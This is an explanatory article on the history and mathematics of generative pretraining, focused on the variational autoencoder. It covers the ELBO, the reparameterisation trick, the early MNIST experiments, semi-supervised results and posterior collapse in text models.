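# Generative pretraining from the variational autoencoder to general-purpose models

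## Background: generative models, latent variables and pretraining

Generative pretraining is a way of building machine learning systems in two steps. Developers first train a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters) to produce data like the data in a large collection of text, images or sound. They then adapt the network to particular uses. The best-known results are large language models, whose training begins with predicting the next piece of a text. The idea is older than these models. One important step came at the end of 2013, when *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) described the variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that has hidden variables and can be trained with ordinary gradient methods.

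A generative model is a model of the probability distribution of data, from which one can draw new examples. A discriminative model, by contrast, learns only to map an input to an answer, such as a photograph to the word "cat". Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, call generative modelling the more general problem and compare it to a meteorologist writing equations for how weather forms. A generative model can also be used to classify data. For example, given one model of type A earthquakes and another of type B, one can classify a new tremor by comparing how probable it is under each model.

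### Likelihood, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A grey-scale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 numbers. Nearly all such lists look like static, and only a few look like digits. A probability model gives every possible list x a number p(x), and these numbers add up to 1. (If pixel values vary continuously, p(x) is a density and an integral replaces the sum.) A good model of digits gives high values to lists that look like digits. Doersch (2016) points out in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* that this alone does not make the model useful, because knowing that one image is improbable does not help anyone make a probable one. We therefore also want a sampling procedure that generates new images with the frequencies given by p.

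The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. For independent observations x₁, …, xₙ, it is the product p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ). Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make this product as large as possible. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to work with, so Jeffares and Liu (2025), in *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, recommend the standard remedy of maximising the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and has its maximum at the same parameters. For a neural network, this is done by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the log-likelihood of a small random batch of examples would change with each parameter and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that raises it.

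Logarithms also convert probabilities into code lengths. If sender and receiver agree on the probabilities beforehand, an event of probability r takes −log₂ r bits to send, so more common events get shorter codes. p_data denotes the distribution the data come from.

- Entropy, H(p_data) = −Σ p_data(x) log₂ p_data(x), is the average message length when the code fits the data exactly.
- Cross-entropy, H(p_data, p) = −Σ p_data(x) log₂ p(x), is the average length when the events come from the data but the code comes from the model.
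- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p_data‖p) = Σ p_data(x) log₂ [p_data(x)/p(x)], is the difference between them, the bits wasted by using the wrong code.

Suppose a town is dry on half its days, rainy on a quarter and snowy on a quarter, and the weather over four days is dry, dry, rain and snow. Three models of the weather compare as follows.

| Model's probabilities (dry, rain, snow) | Likelihood of the four days | Cross-entropy, bits per day | KL divergence from data to model |
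|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 1/128 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1/81 | 1.585 | 0.085 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 1/64 | 1.5 | 0 |

Under the model in the top row a dry day costs 2 bits, a rainy day 2 and a snowy day 1, which averages ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75. The code that fits the town costs 1, 2 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5. The missing quarter of a bit is the KL divergence. In every row the cross-entropy is 1.5 plus the KL divergence, and this holds in general:

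H(p_data, p) = H(p_data) + KL(p_data‖p).

The entropy is a property of the town, so it is the same for every model. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, and both reach their minimum when the model equals the data distribution. The likelihood column ranks the models in the same order because the four days happen to match the town's long-run frequencies, which makes the average of −log₂ p(x) over those days equal to the cross-entropy. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) state in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* that, for their model too, maximising the log probability of the data is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from data to model. The KL divergence is asymmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. For the middle row, the reverse divergence is 0.082 bits instead of 0.085.

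Unlike in the town example, nobody knows p_data or its entropy for photographs or English text. Developers have only a sample from p_data. They can measure a model's cross-entropy on fresh examples but cannot tell how much of it is avoidable error and how much comes from the unpredictability of the data.

### Latent variables and the integral nobody can compute

Pixels depend on one another in complicated ways. In Doersch's example of handwritten digits, if the left half of a picture shows the left half of a 5, the right half should not show part of a 0. It helps to choose the digit before filling in the pixels. The choice of digit is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity z from which the model generates the observation x. Someone who sees only the finished picture has to infer z.

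A latent variable model thus has two parts. The prior, p(z), gives the probability of each setting of the hidden quantity before anyone has seen a picture. The conditional distribution p(x|z) gives the probability of each picture once z is fixed. In practice z has to determine the slant, stroke width and style as well as the digit. These properties are correlated, since people who write fast may slant their digits and also make thinner strokes. Listing such properties by hand would be impractical. The usual solution is to draw z, a list of numbers, from a simple bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and have a neural network turn those numbers into the properties the pictures require. A sufficiently flexible function can do this. In Doersch's small example, the formula z/10 + z/‖z‖ turns a round two-dimensional cloud of points into a ring.

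To train this model by maximum likelihood one needs p(x), and many different settings of z might have produced the same x. One has to add up all of them, each weighted by its prior probability:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

If z were one of ten digits, this would be a sum of ten terms. If z is instead twenty continuous numbers, trying only ten values of each gives 10²⁰ combinations, and each combination requires a run of the network. At a billion runs per second, this would take about three thousand years for a single picture. Hinton and colleagues note that some special cases can be solved exactly, such as mixtures of simple distributions and linear models with Gaussian noise. A model with a neural network between z and x is not one of these cases.

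Estimating p(x) by averaging p(x|z) over randomly drawn values of z fails because it can require too many samples. Doersch illustrates this with a picture of a 2 and two candidate outputs. One is a malformed digit that doesn't look much like a 2, and the other is the same 2 shifted down and to the right by half a pixel. The squared pixel distance from the original is 0.0387 for the malformed digit and 0.2693 for the shifted copy, about seven times as large. Any tolerance strict enough to reject the malformed digit therefore also rejects the shifted copy. With such a strict tolerance, p(x|z) is practically zero for almost every z, and even an accurate model might have to generate many thousands of digits before one was close enough to the original to contribute to the estimate.

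Inferring a picture's hidden causes runs into the same obstacle. By Bayes' rule the posterior distribution is p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x), with the intractable integral in the denominator. Kingma and Welling observe that anyone who could compute p(x) could compute the posterior, and the reverse. Hinton and colleagues illustrate why the posterior is difficult with the example of a house that suddenly jumps. Either an earthquake or a truck hitting the wall could have caused it, and these events are rare and independent. Once the house has jumped, though, news of an earthquake removes nearly all reason to believe in a truck. This effect, in which an observation makes independent causes dependent, is known as explaining away. Because of it, the causes cannot be considered one at a time, and n hidden causes that are each present or absent give 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

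### Labels, targets and stages of training

Supervised learning trains a network to match targets that come from outside the data, such as the label "cat" that somebody has given a photograph. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and the term covers methods as different as sorting customers into clusters and fitting a generative model. Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data itself, for example by hiding the next word of a sentence or a patch of an image and training the network to predict it. The computation is the same as in supervised learning, but the targets are as plentiful as the data and nobody has to write them. Usage varies, and many researchers count self-supervised learning as a branch of unsupervised learning. The term was in use by 1995, when *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues) described its method as a form of "hierarchical self-supervised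 learning".

Pretraining and fine-tuning are stages of training, and in principle either can use any kind of target. Pretraining is the first, large stage, on broad data. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters, usually with far less data and a narrower purpose. Pretraining on unlabelled data is attractive because such data is much cheaper than labelled data. If pretraining gives the network useful internal features, fine-tuning may need only a few labels.

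### The plain autoencoder

An autoencoder is a simple self-supervised network whose target is its own input. An encoder maps the input x to a code z, and a decoder maps z back to a reconstruction of x. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the input, commonly measured as the sum of squared differences between pixels. If the code were as large as the input, the network could simply copy the input, so designers usually make the code much smaller, perhaps 30 numbers for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Jeffares and Liu describe the result as a form of lossy compression. For the decoder to produce a recognisable digit, the 30 numbers have to encode whatever distinguishes one digit from another.

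Training an autoencoder does not ensure that its decoder will turn 30 random numbers into a plausible new picture. The objective measures only how well the training pictures are reconstructed and does not constrain where their codes lie. The codes for 1s may end up in one small region and the codes for 7s in another far away, with an empty stretch between them. The decoder was never trained on codes from that stretch, so its output there can be anything. There is also no p(z) from which to draw codes, and hence no p(x). One can fit a second model to the codes afterwards, but then that model, rather than the autoencoder, determines which codes are probable. Variants of the autoencoder have the same problem. Doersch notes that sampling from sparse and denoising autoencoders requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow procedure that moves from one candidate to the next in many small random steps.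 In a VAE, by contrast, the designers fix p(z) in advance.

### The position in 2013

Researchers had been training encoders and decoders side by side for almost twenty years. The Helmholtz machine of 1995 is a network with recognition connections, which run from the image up through layers of hidden units, and generative connections, which run back down. In *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks*, Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) trained it in two alternating phases. In the wake phase, the recognition connections turn a real image into hidden activity, and the generative connections learn to reconstruct each layer from the one above. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce a "fantasy" image from the top down, and the recognition connections learn to recover the hidden activity that produced it. With one network per digit, this method misclassified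 4.8% of new handwritten digits, against 5.6% for the best supervised network they tried. Its main weakness was that the sleep phase trains the recognition connections on fantasies that at first look little like real data. Kingma and Welling add that the algorithm was inefficient and did not optimise any single objective.

According to *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, deep networks had generally performed no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues addressed this problem with deep belief networks. They trained one layer at a time, each as a generative model of the output of the layer below, and then fine-tuned the whole network. It misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 digits in the standard MNIST test set, compared with 1.5% for the best general-purpose networks trained by backpropagation, the usual supervised method. Denoising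 autoencoders offered another way to pretrain a network without labels. They receive a damaged input, such as a picture with some pixels set to zero, and learn to restore the original.

In 2012 a deep network trained only on labelled photographs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Better network components and training methods had made it possible to train deep networks from random initial parameters, and unsupervised pretraining seemed unnecessary where labels were plentiful.

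### The claim under examination

Kingma and Welling still held the older hope in 2019, writing cautiously that predicting the immediate future "may help us build useful abstractions of the world" that serve many later tasks. For example, a model that has to predict the right half of a picture of a digit from the left half will do badly unless it captures which digit is there, and it can learn this without labels. A model trained on a large part of everything people have written or photographed has correspondingly more to capture.

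There were also good reasons for doubt. Likelihood rewards accuracy on every pixel, but the shifted 2 shows that an image can have large pixel errors and still depict the same digit. Kingma and Welling themselves concede that, given enough labelled data, a purely discriminative model will typically make fewer classification errors. Beyond reducing the need for labels, the strong form of the claim is that a large enough model can gain general ability by learning to generate broad enough data.

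## How the variational autoencoder works

A latent variable model with a neural network is easy to sample from, but its likelihood is intractable. The variational autoencoder keeps the sampling procedure and replaces the likelihood with a lower bound that can be estimated from one random draw per example. Training raises that bound in small gradient steps.

### Prior, decoder and encoder

Kingma and Welling fix the prior p(z) as a standard Gaussian, in which each of the J latent numbers has mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others. The prior therefore has no parameters to learn. The decoder is a neural network with parameters θ that maps z to a distribution p(x|z) over data. For black-and-white images it outputs a number yᵢ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the probability that the pixel is white (xᵢ = 1), and

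log p(x|z) = Σᵢ [xᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ)].

For continuous data, the decoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each pixel. The log-probability falls with the squared distance between the data and the mean. To make a new picture, one samples z from the prior, runs the decoder on it and samples the pixels from the resulting Gaussians.

Training also requires estimating which values of z could have produced a given picture. The exact posterior p(z|x) is intractable, so a second network, the encoder, approximates it using its own parameters φ. For each input x, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every latent number, and these define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x). A VAE thus assigns each picture a small range of possible codes, rather than the single code that a plain autoencoder assigns. Kingma and Welling treat the latent numbers as independent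 under q(z|x), but they stress that the method does not depend on this simplification.

### The evidence lower bound

The training objective follows from a rearrangement of Bayes' rule. Since p(z|x) = p(x, z)/p(x), we have log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z|x) for any z whatever. Subtracting log q(z|x) and adding it back gives

log p(x) = [log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + [log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)].

The left side does not contain z, so it stays the same when we average both sides over values of z drawn from q(z|x). Writing E_q for that average, we get

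log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)).

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The second is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is never larger than log p(x), and the two are equal only when the encoder's distribution matches the posterior exactly. (Logarithms from here on are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Many textbooks derive the same bound from Jensen's inequality. In their 2019 introduction, Kingma and Welling prefer the derivation above because it also gives the size of the gap between the ELBO and log p(x).

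The ELBO depends only on the prior, the decoder's probability and the encoder's probability, all of which the designers can evaluate. The intractable posterior appears only in the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO, which equals the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the posterior. If θ stays fixed and only the encoder changes, log p(x) stays constant, so any rise in the ELBO comes with an equal fall in the KL divergence. Training the encoder to raise the ELBO therefore brings its distribution closer to the posterior without requiring anyone to compute the posterior.

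Changing θ can raise the ELBO either by raising log p(x) or by giving the new posterior a shape that the encoder can match more easily. The decoder with the highest ELBO therefore does not always have the highest likelihood. *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (Yang, 2022) relates the encoder and decoder updates to expectation maximisation (EM), a classical algorithm that alternates between computing the exact posterior for every example and improving the model with those posteriors held fixed. The VAE performs approximate versions of both steps at once.

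A second form of the ELBO makes the link to autoencoders visible. Since log p(x, z) = log p(x|z) + log p(z),

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction, meaning how probable the decoder makes x given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). The second term penalizes the KL divergence of q(z|x) from the known prior. The gap is also a KL divergence, but it compares q(z|x) with the unknown posterior.

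When both distributions are Gaussian, the penalty needs no sampling. The average of log p(z) under q is −½ Σⱼ (log 2π + μⱼ² + σⱼ²), and the average of log q(z|x) is −½ Σⱼ (log 2π + 1 + log σⱼ²). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Moving one mean to 3 adds 4.5 nats. Narrowing one standard deviation to 0.1 adds 1.8 nats, and the penalty grows without limit as the cloud shrinks to a point. Both effects discourage the scattered codes of the plain autoencoder. Kingma and Welling add that the bound fixes the weight of the penalty, whereas users of earlier regularised autoencoders had to tune it.

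### An example with an exact answer

Let x and z each be a single number, with prior N(0, 1) and decoder N(z, 1), so that x equals z plus standard Gaussian noise. Then p(x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and for x = 2 the exact log-likelihood is −½ log(4π) − 2²/4 = −2.266. The exact posterior is also Gaussian, with mean 1, halfway between the prior's mean and the observation, and variance 0.5 (standard deviation 0.707).

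For an encoder output with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reconstruction term is −½ log(2π) − ½[(2 − μ)² + σ²]. The table compares four possible outputs.

| Encoder output for x = 2 | Reconstruction | KL to prior | ELBO | Gap to −2.266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0, σ = 1 | −3.419 | 0 | −3.419 | 1.153 |
| μ = 2, σ = 0.1 | −0.924 | 3.808 | −4.732 | 2.466 |
| μ = 1, σ = 0.5 | −1.544 | 0.818 | −2.362 | 0.097 |
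| μ = 1, σ = 0.707 | −1.669 | 0.597 | −2.266 | 0 |

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the encoder returns the prior and ignores x. The penalty is then zero, but the reconstruction is bad. A VAE can get stuck in this state for every input, a failure called posterior collapse. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the reconstruction is the best of the four but the ELBO is the worst. Training on reconstruction alone would narrow the encoder's distribution further, towards a single point at z = 2.

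The output μ = 1, σ = 0.5 has the right mean, but its standard deviation is too small. Its ELBO is −1.544 − 0.818 = −2.362. The gap of 0.097 is the KL divergence from N(1, 0.25) to the true posterior N(1, 0.5) (the second parameter is the variance), calculated as ½(0.25/0.5 − 1 − log(0.25/0.5)) = 0.097. Increasing σ to the correct value of 0.707 worsens the reconstruction term but reduces the penalty by more, which closes the gap. In a real VAE, the first three columns of numbers are available during training, but the last is not.

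### Reparameterisation

Training requires the gradient of the ELBO with respect to both the decoder's parameters θ and the encoder's parameters φ. The gradient for θ is simple to estimate by drawing z from q(z|x) and differentiating log p(x|z). The gradient for φ is harder because φ determines the distribution from which z is drawn. Once a program has drawn a value such as z = 1.3, ordinary differentiation treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through z to μ and σ.

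A standard identity offers one way round. For any function f,

∇_φ E_q[f(z)] = E_q[f(z) ∇_φ log q(z|x)].

One draws some values of z, multiplies the gradient of log q at each by f(z), and averages the results. This estimate is right on average, but it uses only the values of f at the sampled points, not its slope, so it can find the uphill direction only by comparing noisy values. Kingma and Welling judged the variance of this estimator too high for practical use. Other researchers had already tried to reduce it with control variates, correction terms that cancel part of the noise.

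The VAE instead generates z in a different way. Draw ε from a standard Gaussian and set

z = μ + σε.

The distribution of z is unchanged, but the randomness now enters through ε, which does not depend on φ. With ε held fixed, z is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, with ∂z/∂μ = 1 and ∂z/∂σ = ε. The chain rule can therefore be applied from the reconstruction term back through the decoder to z, and from z into the encoder. Researchers call this way of sampling z the reparameterisation trick.

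In the example above, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the exact gradient of the reconstruction term with respect to μ is 1. For the draws ε = 1 and ε = −1, the plain estimator gives −2.09 and 4.09, and the reparameterised one gives 0.5 and 1.5. Both pairs average to 1. Over all values of ε, the plain estimator has a variance of about 15.2 and the reparameterised one has a variance of 0.25, so the plain estimator needs about 61 times as many samples for the same precision.

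The plain estimator is at a disadvantage even with one latent variable, and the disadvantage grows with the size of the code. In *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) report that the variance of this estimator, which they call by its reinforcement-learning name, REINFORCE, grows in proportion to the number of latent variables, while the variance of their own Gaussian estimator stays below a constant. The plain method multiplies the gradient for every latent variable by the same overall score, so noise from each variable affects the gradients for all the others.

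The reparameterization trick works when z can be written as a smooth function of the parameters and noise from a fixed distribution. Kingma and Welling list three ways to find such a function: shifting and scaling a standard distribution, as with the Gaussian; passing uniform noise through the inverse of a cumulative distribution function; or combining simpler transformations. None of these works directly for a discrete latent variable, because its value cannot change gradually from, say, 3 to 4. Wake-sleep training handles discrete variables, which Kingma and Welling acknowledge as an advantage of the older method.

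By 2013, operations researchers had been using the underlying idea since the 1980s under the name "pathwise gradients", and Rezende and colleagues trace their Gaussian formulas to theorems from 1958 and 1964. Applying the idea to the ELBO let researchers train an encoder and a decoder together by ordinary backpropagation.

### One encoder for all the data

Older variational methods fitted a separate approximate posterior to each example. With 20 latent numbers, every picture needs its own 20 means and 20 standard deviations, so 50,000 pictures need 2 million numbers. Yang points out that this total grows in proportion to the dataset. Each new picture also needs its own round of optimisation to find its code.

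A VAE uses the same encoder for every picture. An encoder with 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and 40 outputs has 412,540 parameters, whether the dataset holds a thousand pictures or a billion. Encoding a new picture takes one pass through the network. Learning from one slanted 7 also improves the encoder's output for the next. This is called amortised inference because the work of training the encoder is spread over all the pictures it later encodes.

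Because all pictures share one encoder, its output for any single picture can at best equal the mean and standard deviation that a separate optimisation would find, and it will often be less accurate. An encoder can also fit the training pictures but fail on new ones. Rezende and colleagues added noise to the encoder's inputs and samples during training, and they report that without it the encoder could not give accurate inferences for unseen data.

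### The training loop

Kingma and Welling named the complete procedure Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes. From random initial parameters, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random minibatch of M examples from the N in the dataset.
2. Run the encoder on each example x to obtain μ and σ.
3. Draw fresh noise ε for each example and compute z = μ + σε.
4. Run the decoder on z and compute log p(x|z).
5. Subtract the closed-form KL penalty to get an estimate of the ELBO for that example. Add up the estimates and multiply by N/M to estimate the total for the whole dataset.
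6. Backpropagate through the decoder, z and the encoder, and update θ and φ together.

The gradient estimate varies with the random choice of minibatch and the random noise ε, but it is correct on average. "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" reports that one noise sample per example was enough in its experiments as long as the minibatch was large, for instance 100 examples.

In the small example, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. If the draw is ε = 0.6, then z = 1.3 and the log-probability of x = 2 is −0.919 − ½(0.7)² = −1.164. Subtracting the penalty of 0.818 gives an ELBO estimate of −1.982, which is higher than the true log-likelihood of −2.266. The bound holds for the average over ε, so a single estimate can be above or below the true log-likelihood.

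The slope of log p(x|z) at z = 1.3 is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7. The gradient for the mean is this slope minus the penalty's gradient, μ, which gives 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The gradient for the standard deviation is the slope times ε, minus the penalty's gradient, σ − 1/σ, which gives 0.42 + 1.5 = 1.92. The step therefore lowers μ a little and raises σ. Averaged over ε, the two gradients are 0 and 1, so μ is already at its optimum and σ should grow until it reaches 0.707. In a real VAE, the backward pass continues into the encoder's weights and also gives the gradient for the decoder's weights.

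### The first experiments

Kingma and Welling tested the method on two sets of small grey-scale images, the MNIST digits and Frey Face. Frey Face contains almost 2,000 pictures of facial expressions at 28 by 20 pixels. The encoder and decoder each had a single hidden layer, with 500 units for the digits and 200 for the faces. Kingma and Welling used minibatches of 100 and one noise sample per image. For comparison, they trained the same encoder and decoder with the wake-sleep algorithm.

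"Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" reports that the VAE's lower bound rose considerably faster than wake-sleep's and ended higher, on both datasets and at every code size tried. Adding more latent variables than the data needed did not cause overfitting, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty. That protection did not extend to the networks' weights, so the model for the face dataset used a smaller hidden layer to prevent overfitting. Training took 20 to 40 minutes per million samples on an ordinary processor of the time.

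This comparison used the bound to measure both methods, though the VAE maximises it and wake-sleep does not. A higher bound can come from a better generative model, a more accurate encoder, or both. To separate the two, Kingma and Welling also estimated the likelihood itself, using slow sampling from the posterior. Their estimator became unreliable for larger codes, so they ran this test only on digits, with 3 latent variables and 100 hidden units.

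The likelihood test added a third method, Monte Carlo EM, which has no encoder. For each image, it samples from the true posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, then uses the samples to update the decoder. Running a separate chain for each image was too slow for the full MNIST training set, so the three-way comparison had to include a smaller training set.

The experiments showed that the algorithm optimised its objective well on simple images. Kingma and Welling did not measure the likelihood of the larger models or test whether the codes helped with any other task. They used shallow networks and left deeper and convolutional ones to future work. They showed examples of the generated images but did not measure their quality.

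### The independent work at DeepMind

Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra developed essentially the same method at Google DeepMind and posted it in January 2014, a few weeks after Kingma and Welling. Each paper describes the other as independent work. The DeepMind model has several layers of latent variables, and each layer transforms the output of the one above and adds fresh Gaussian noise. The single-layer VAE is the simplest case. Rezende and colleagues began from formulas for the gradients of averages over a Gaussian. One of these needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large codes, so they too rewrote the Gaussian as a transformation of standard noise.

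Their experiments provide some evidence that the Amsterdam paper lacks. With only two latent variables, they could map the true posterior for individual digits on a fine grid. It was usually round or elliptical, which supports the choice of a Gaussian encoder. Very few samples from the prior landed in the region where the posterior was large, while the encoder's samples fell mostly inside it. An encoder with independent latent variables did not capture the tilt of the ellipses, but a slightly richer Gaussian did.

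They also compared their model's likelihoods with those of other models on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods on test images, in nats, so lower is better.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Factor analysis (a linear latent variable model) | 106.00 |
| Wake-sleep | 91.3 |
| Rezende and colleagues, independent latent numbers | 87.30 |
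| Rezende and colleagues, richer Gaussian encoder | 86.60 |
| Best autoregressive model in the comparison | 85.10 |
| Deep belief network (approximate) | 84.55 |

The improvement of 4.7 nats over wake-sleep means that the new model assigned a typical test digit about 110 times the probability. The deep belief network and an autoregressive model, which generates an image pixel by pixel, still scored better. The new method's advantage was that it combined a competitive likelihood with fast sampling, fast inference and training that scaled to large datasets.

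The same model could fill in missing parts of images, though it had not been trained to do so. Rezende and colleagues deleted 60% or 80% of the pixels at random, or a whole square, and then alternated between encoding the image and regenerating the missing pixels. The completions were plausible, and when the remaining pixels could belong to more than one digit, successive rounds could turn a 9 into a 7. The model could fill in missing pixels because a model of whole images also implies which pixels are likely to go with the visible ones.

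A decade later, Kingma and Welling's paper won the first Test of Time award from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where they had presented it. The award recognized papers from 2013 and 2014 with lasting impact. ICLR (2024) wrote that the paper "spearheaded the integration of deep learning with scalable probabilistic inference" and also mentioned the concurrent work of Rezende and colleagues.

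### Learning from few labels

Two authors from each team soon worked together to test whether learning to generate images helps a computer classify them, which neither original paper had done. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) used 50,000 MNIST training images, keeping the labels of as few as 100 of them, ten for each digit, and leaving the rest unlabeled.

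The first model, M1, is an ordinary VAE trained on all the images. A separate classifier then learns from the codes of the labelled images instead of their pixels. The second model, M2, adds the label y to the generative model as another latent variable, so the decoder produces an image from a digit class y and a continuous code z. The ELBO uses an image's label if it has one. Otherwise, the encoder outputs a probability for each of the ten classes and the ELBO averages over all ten, which avoids reparameterising a discrete variable.

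In M2 as described so far, the part of the encoder that predicts labels appears only in the objective for unlabelled images, so it learns nothing directly from the labels. Kingma and colleagues therefore added an ordinary classification loss for the labelled images. For the combined model, M1+M2, they first trained M1 and then trained M2 on M1's codes. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each method misclassified. The transductive support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that also uses unlabelled images, placing its boundaries where few of those images lie.

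| Labelled images | Convolutional network | Transductive SVM on pixels | Transductive SVM on M1 codes | Best earlier method | M2 | M1+M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.98 | 16.81 | 11.82 | 8.10 | 11.97 | 3.33 |
| 600 | 7.68 | 6.16 | 5.72 | 5.13 | 4.94 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.24 | 3.64 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| 3,000 | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.49 | 2.57 | 3.92 | 2.18 |

With 100 labels, the combined model made fewer than half as many errors as the best earlier method and about a seventh as many as the convolutional network. This is early evidence that generative learning can help with another task. The most direct comparison is between the two transductive SVM columns, which apply the same kind of classifier to pixels and to VAE codes. Using the codes cut the error from 16.81% to 11.82% with 100 labels, but gave no benefit with 3,000. The combined model's lead over the best earlier method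 also shrank to less than half a percentage point at 3,000 labels, so generative training on MNIST mainly made up for missing labels.

M2 also learned to separate the class of a digit from its style. Holding z fixed and changing y produced all ten digits in the same handwriting, although nobody had labelled any image for slant or stroke width.

Results were weaker on harder images. On photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labels, the transductive SVM misclassified 66.55% of digits using the original features and 54.33% using M1 codes. The combined model still misclassified 36.02%, which leaves it of little practical use. On NORB, a set of photographs of toy objects, the codes reduced the SVM's error from 26.00% to 18.79%. M2 also needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because each unlabelled image requires a separate evaluation of the decoder for every possible label. This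 is manageable with ten digits, but a thousand object categories would need a thousand evaluations per image.

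## What the latent code stores, and when it goes unused

VAE codes helped to classify digits when labels were scarce, but the ELBO has no term for how useful a code is. Maximum likelihood depends only on p(x), and models with very different latent variables, or with none, can have the same p(x). Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, therefore call representation learning through generative modelling ill-posed without further assumptions. Early VAEs for text showed that a model can reach a good likelihood even when its code carries no information about the text.

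### Posterior collapse in a sentence model

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, wanted a code for whole-sentence properties such as topic and style. Their encoder, a recurrent neural network, read a sentence one word at a time and output a Gaussian over z. Their decoder, a second recurrent network, generated the sentence word by word, computing the probabilities for each word from z and the words before it.

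Such a decoder is a complete language model even without z. Any distribution over sentences can be written as the probability of the first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so a large enough network can represent it without a latent variable. Using z also incurs the KL penalty. Early in training the code is mostly noise, and the decoder improves faster by relying on the previous words. The encoder can then remove the penalty by returning the prior for every sentence, after which almost no gradient passes between the two networks. Bowman and colleagues report that nearly all straightforward training runs ended in this posterior collapse, with a KL term of zero. In *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018), a text VAE trained without the usual countermeasure also collapsed, producing nearly the same sentence from different draws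 of z.

Bowman and colleagues used countermeasures that got the code to carry some information. The table gives the average loss per test sentence, in nats (lower is better), on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

| Decoder | Latent code | Reconstruction | KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the previous words | None | 100 | – | 100 |
| Sees the previous words | VAE | 99 | 2 | 101 |
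| Does not see them | None | 135 | – | 135 |
| Does not see them | VAE | 110 | 15 | 125 |

The VAE totals are upper bounds on the true values, which puts the VAE at a slight disadvantage. With the ordinary decoder, the code saves about 1 nat in predicting the words but adds 2 nats to the total. With the decoder that cannot see the previous words, it saves 25 and adds 15. The encoder thus learned to store mainly information that the decoder could not get from neighbouring words using fewer nats.

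### The same ELBO with different codes

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe this trade-off with two terms from the theory of lossy compression. The rate R is the KL penalty averaged over the data. The distortion D is the average of −log p(x|z), the error in reconstructing x from its code. The average ELBO is −(D + R), so its value determines only their sum.

Suppose the data are strings of 20 letters, and each string is all A or all B with equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. One model ignores z, and its decoder picks the first letter at random and copies it 19 times. A second model has a latent coin with a fair prior. Its encoder sets the coin to match the string, and its decoder writes the letter the coin indicates. Both models reproduce the data distribution exactly. The table adds a model whose encoder sets the coin correctly only 90% of the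 time, and one whose decoder has to choose every letter independently.

| Model | D (bits) | R (bits) | D + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying decoder, z ignored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copying decoder, coin 90% reliable | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Copying decoder, coin fully reliable | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent letters, z ignored | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first three models have the same ELBO and likelihood, but their codes store 0, about 0.5 and 1 bit respectively. Training favors using z only when the decoder treats the letters as independent, because storing the letter in z then reduces the loss from 20 bits to 1. The first VAEs for images learned informative codes without special measures because their decoders likewise treated the pixels as independent given z.

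The quantity of interest is the mutual information I between x and z, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Alemi and colleagues show that

H(p_data) − D ≤ I ≤ R.

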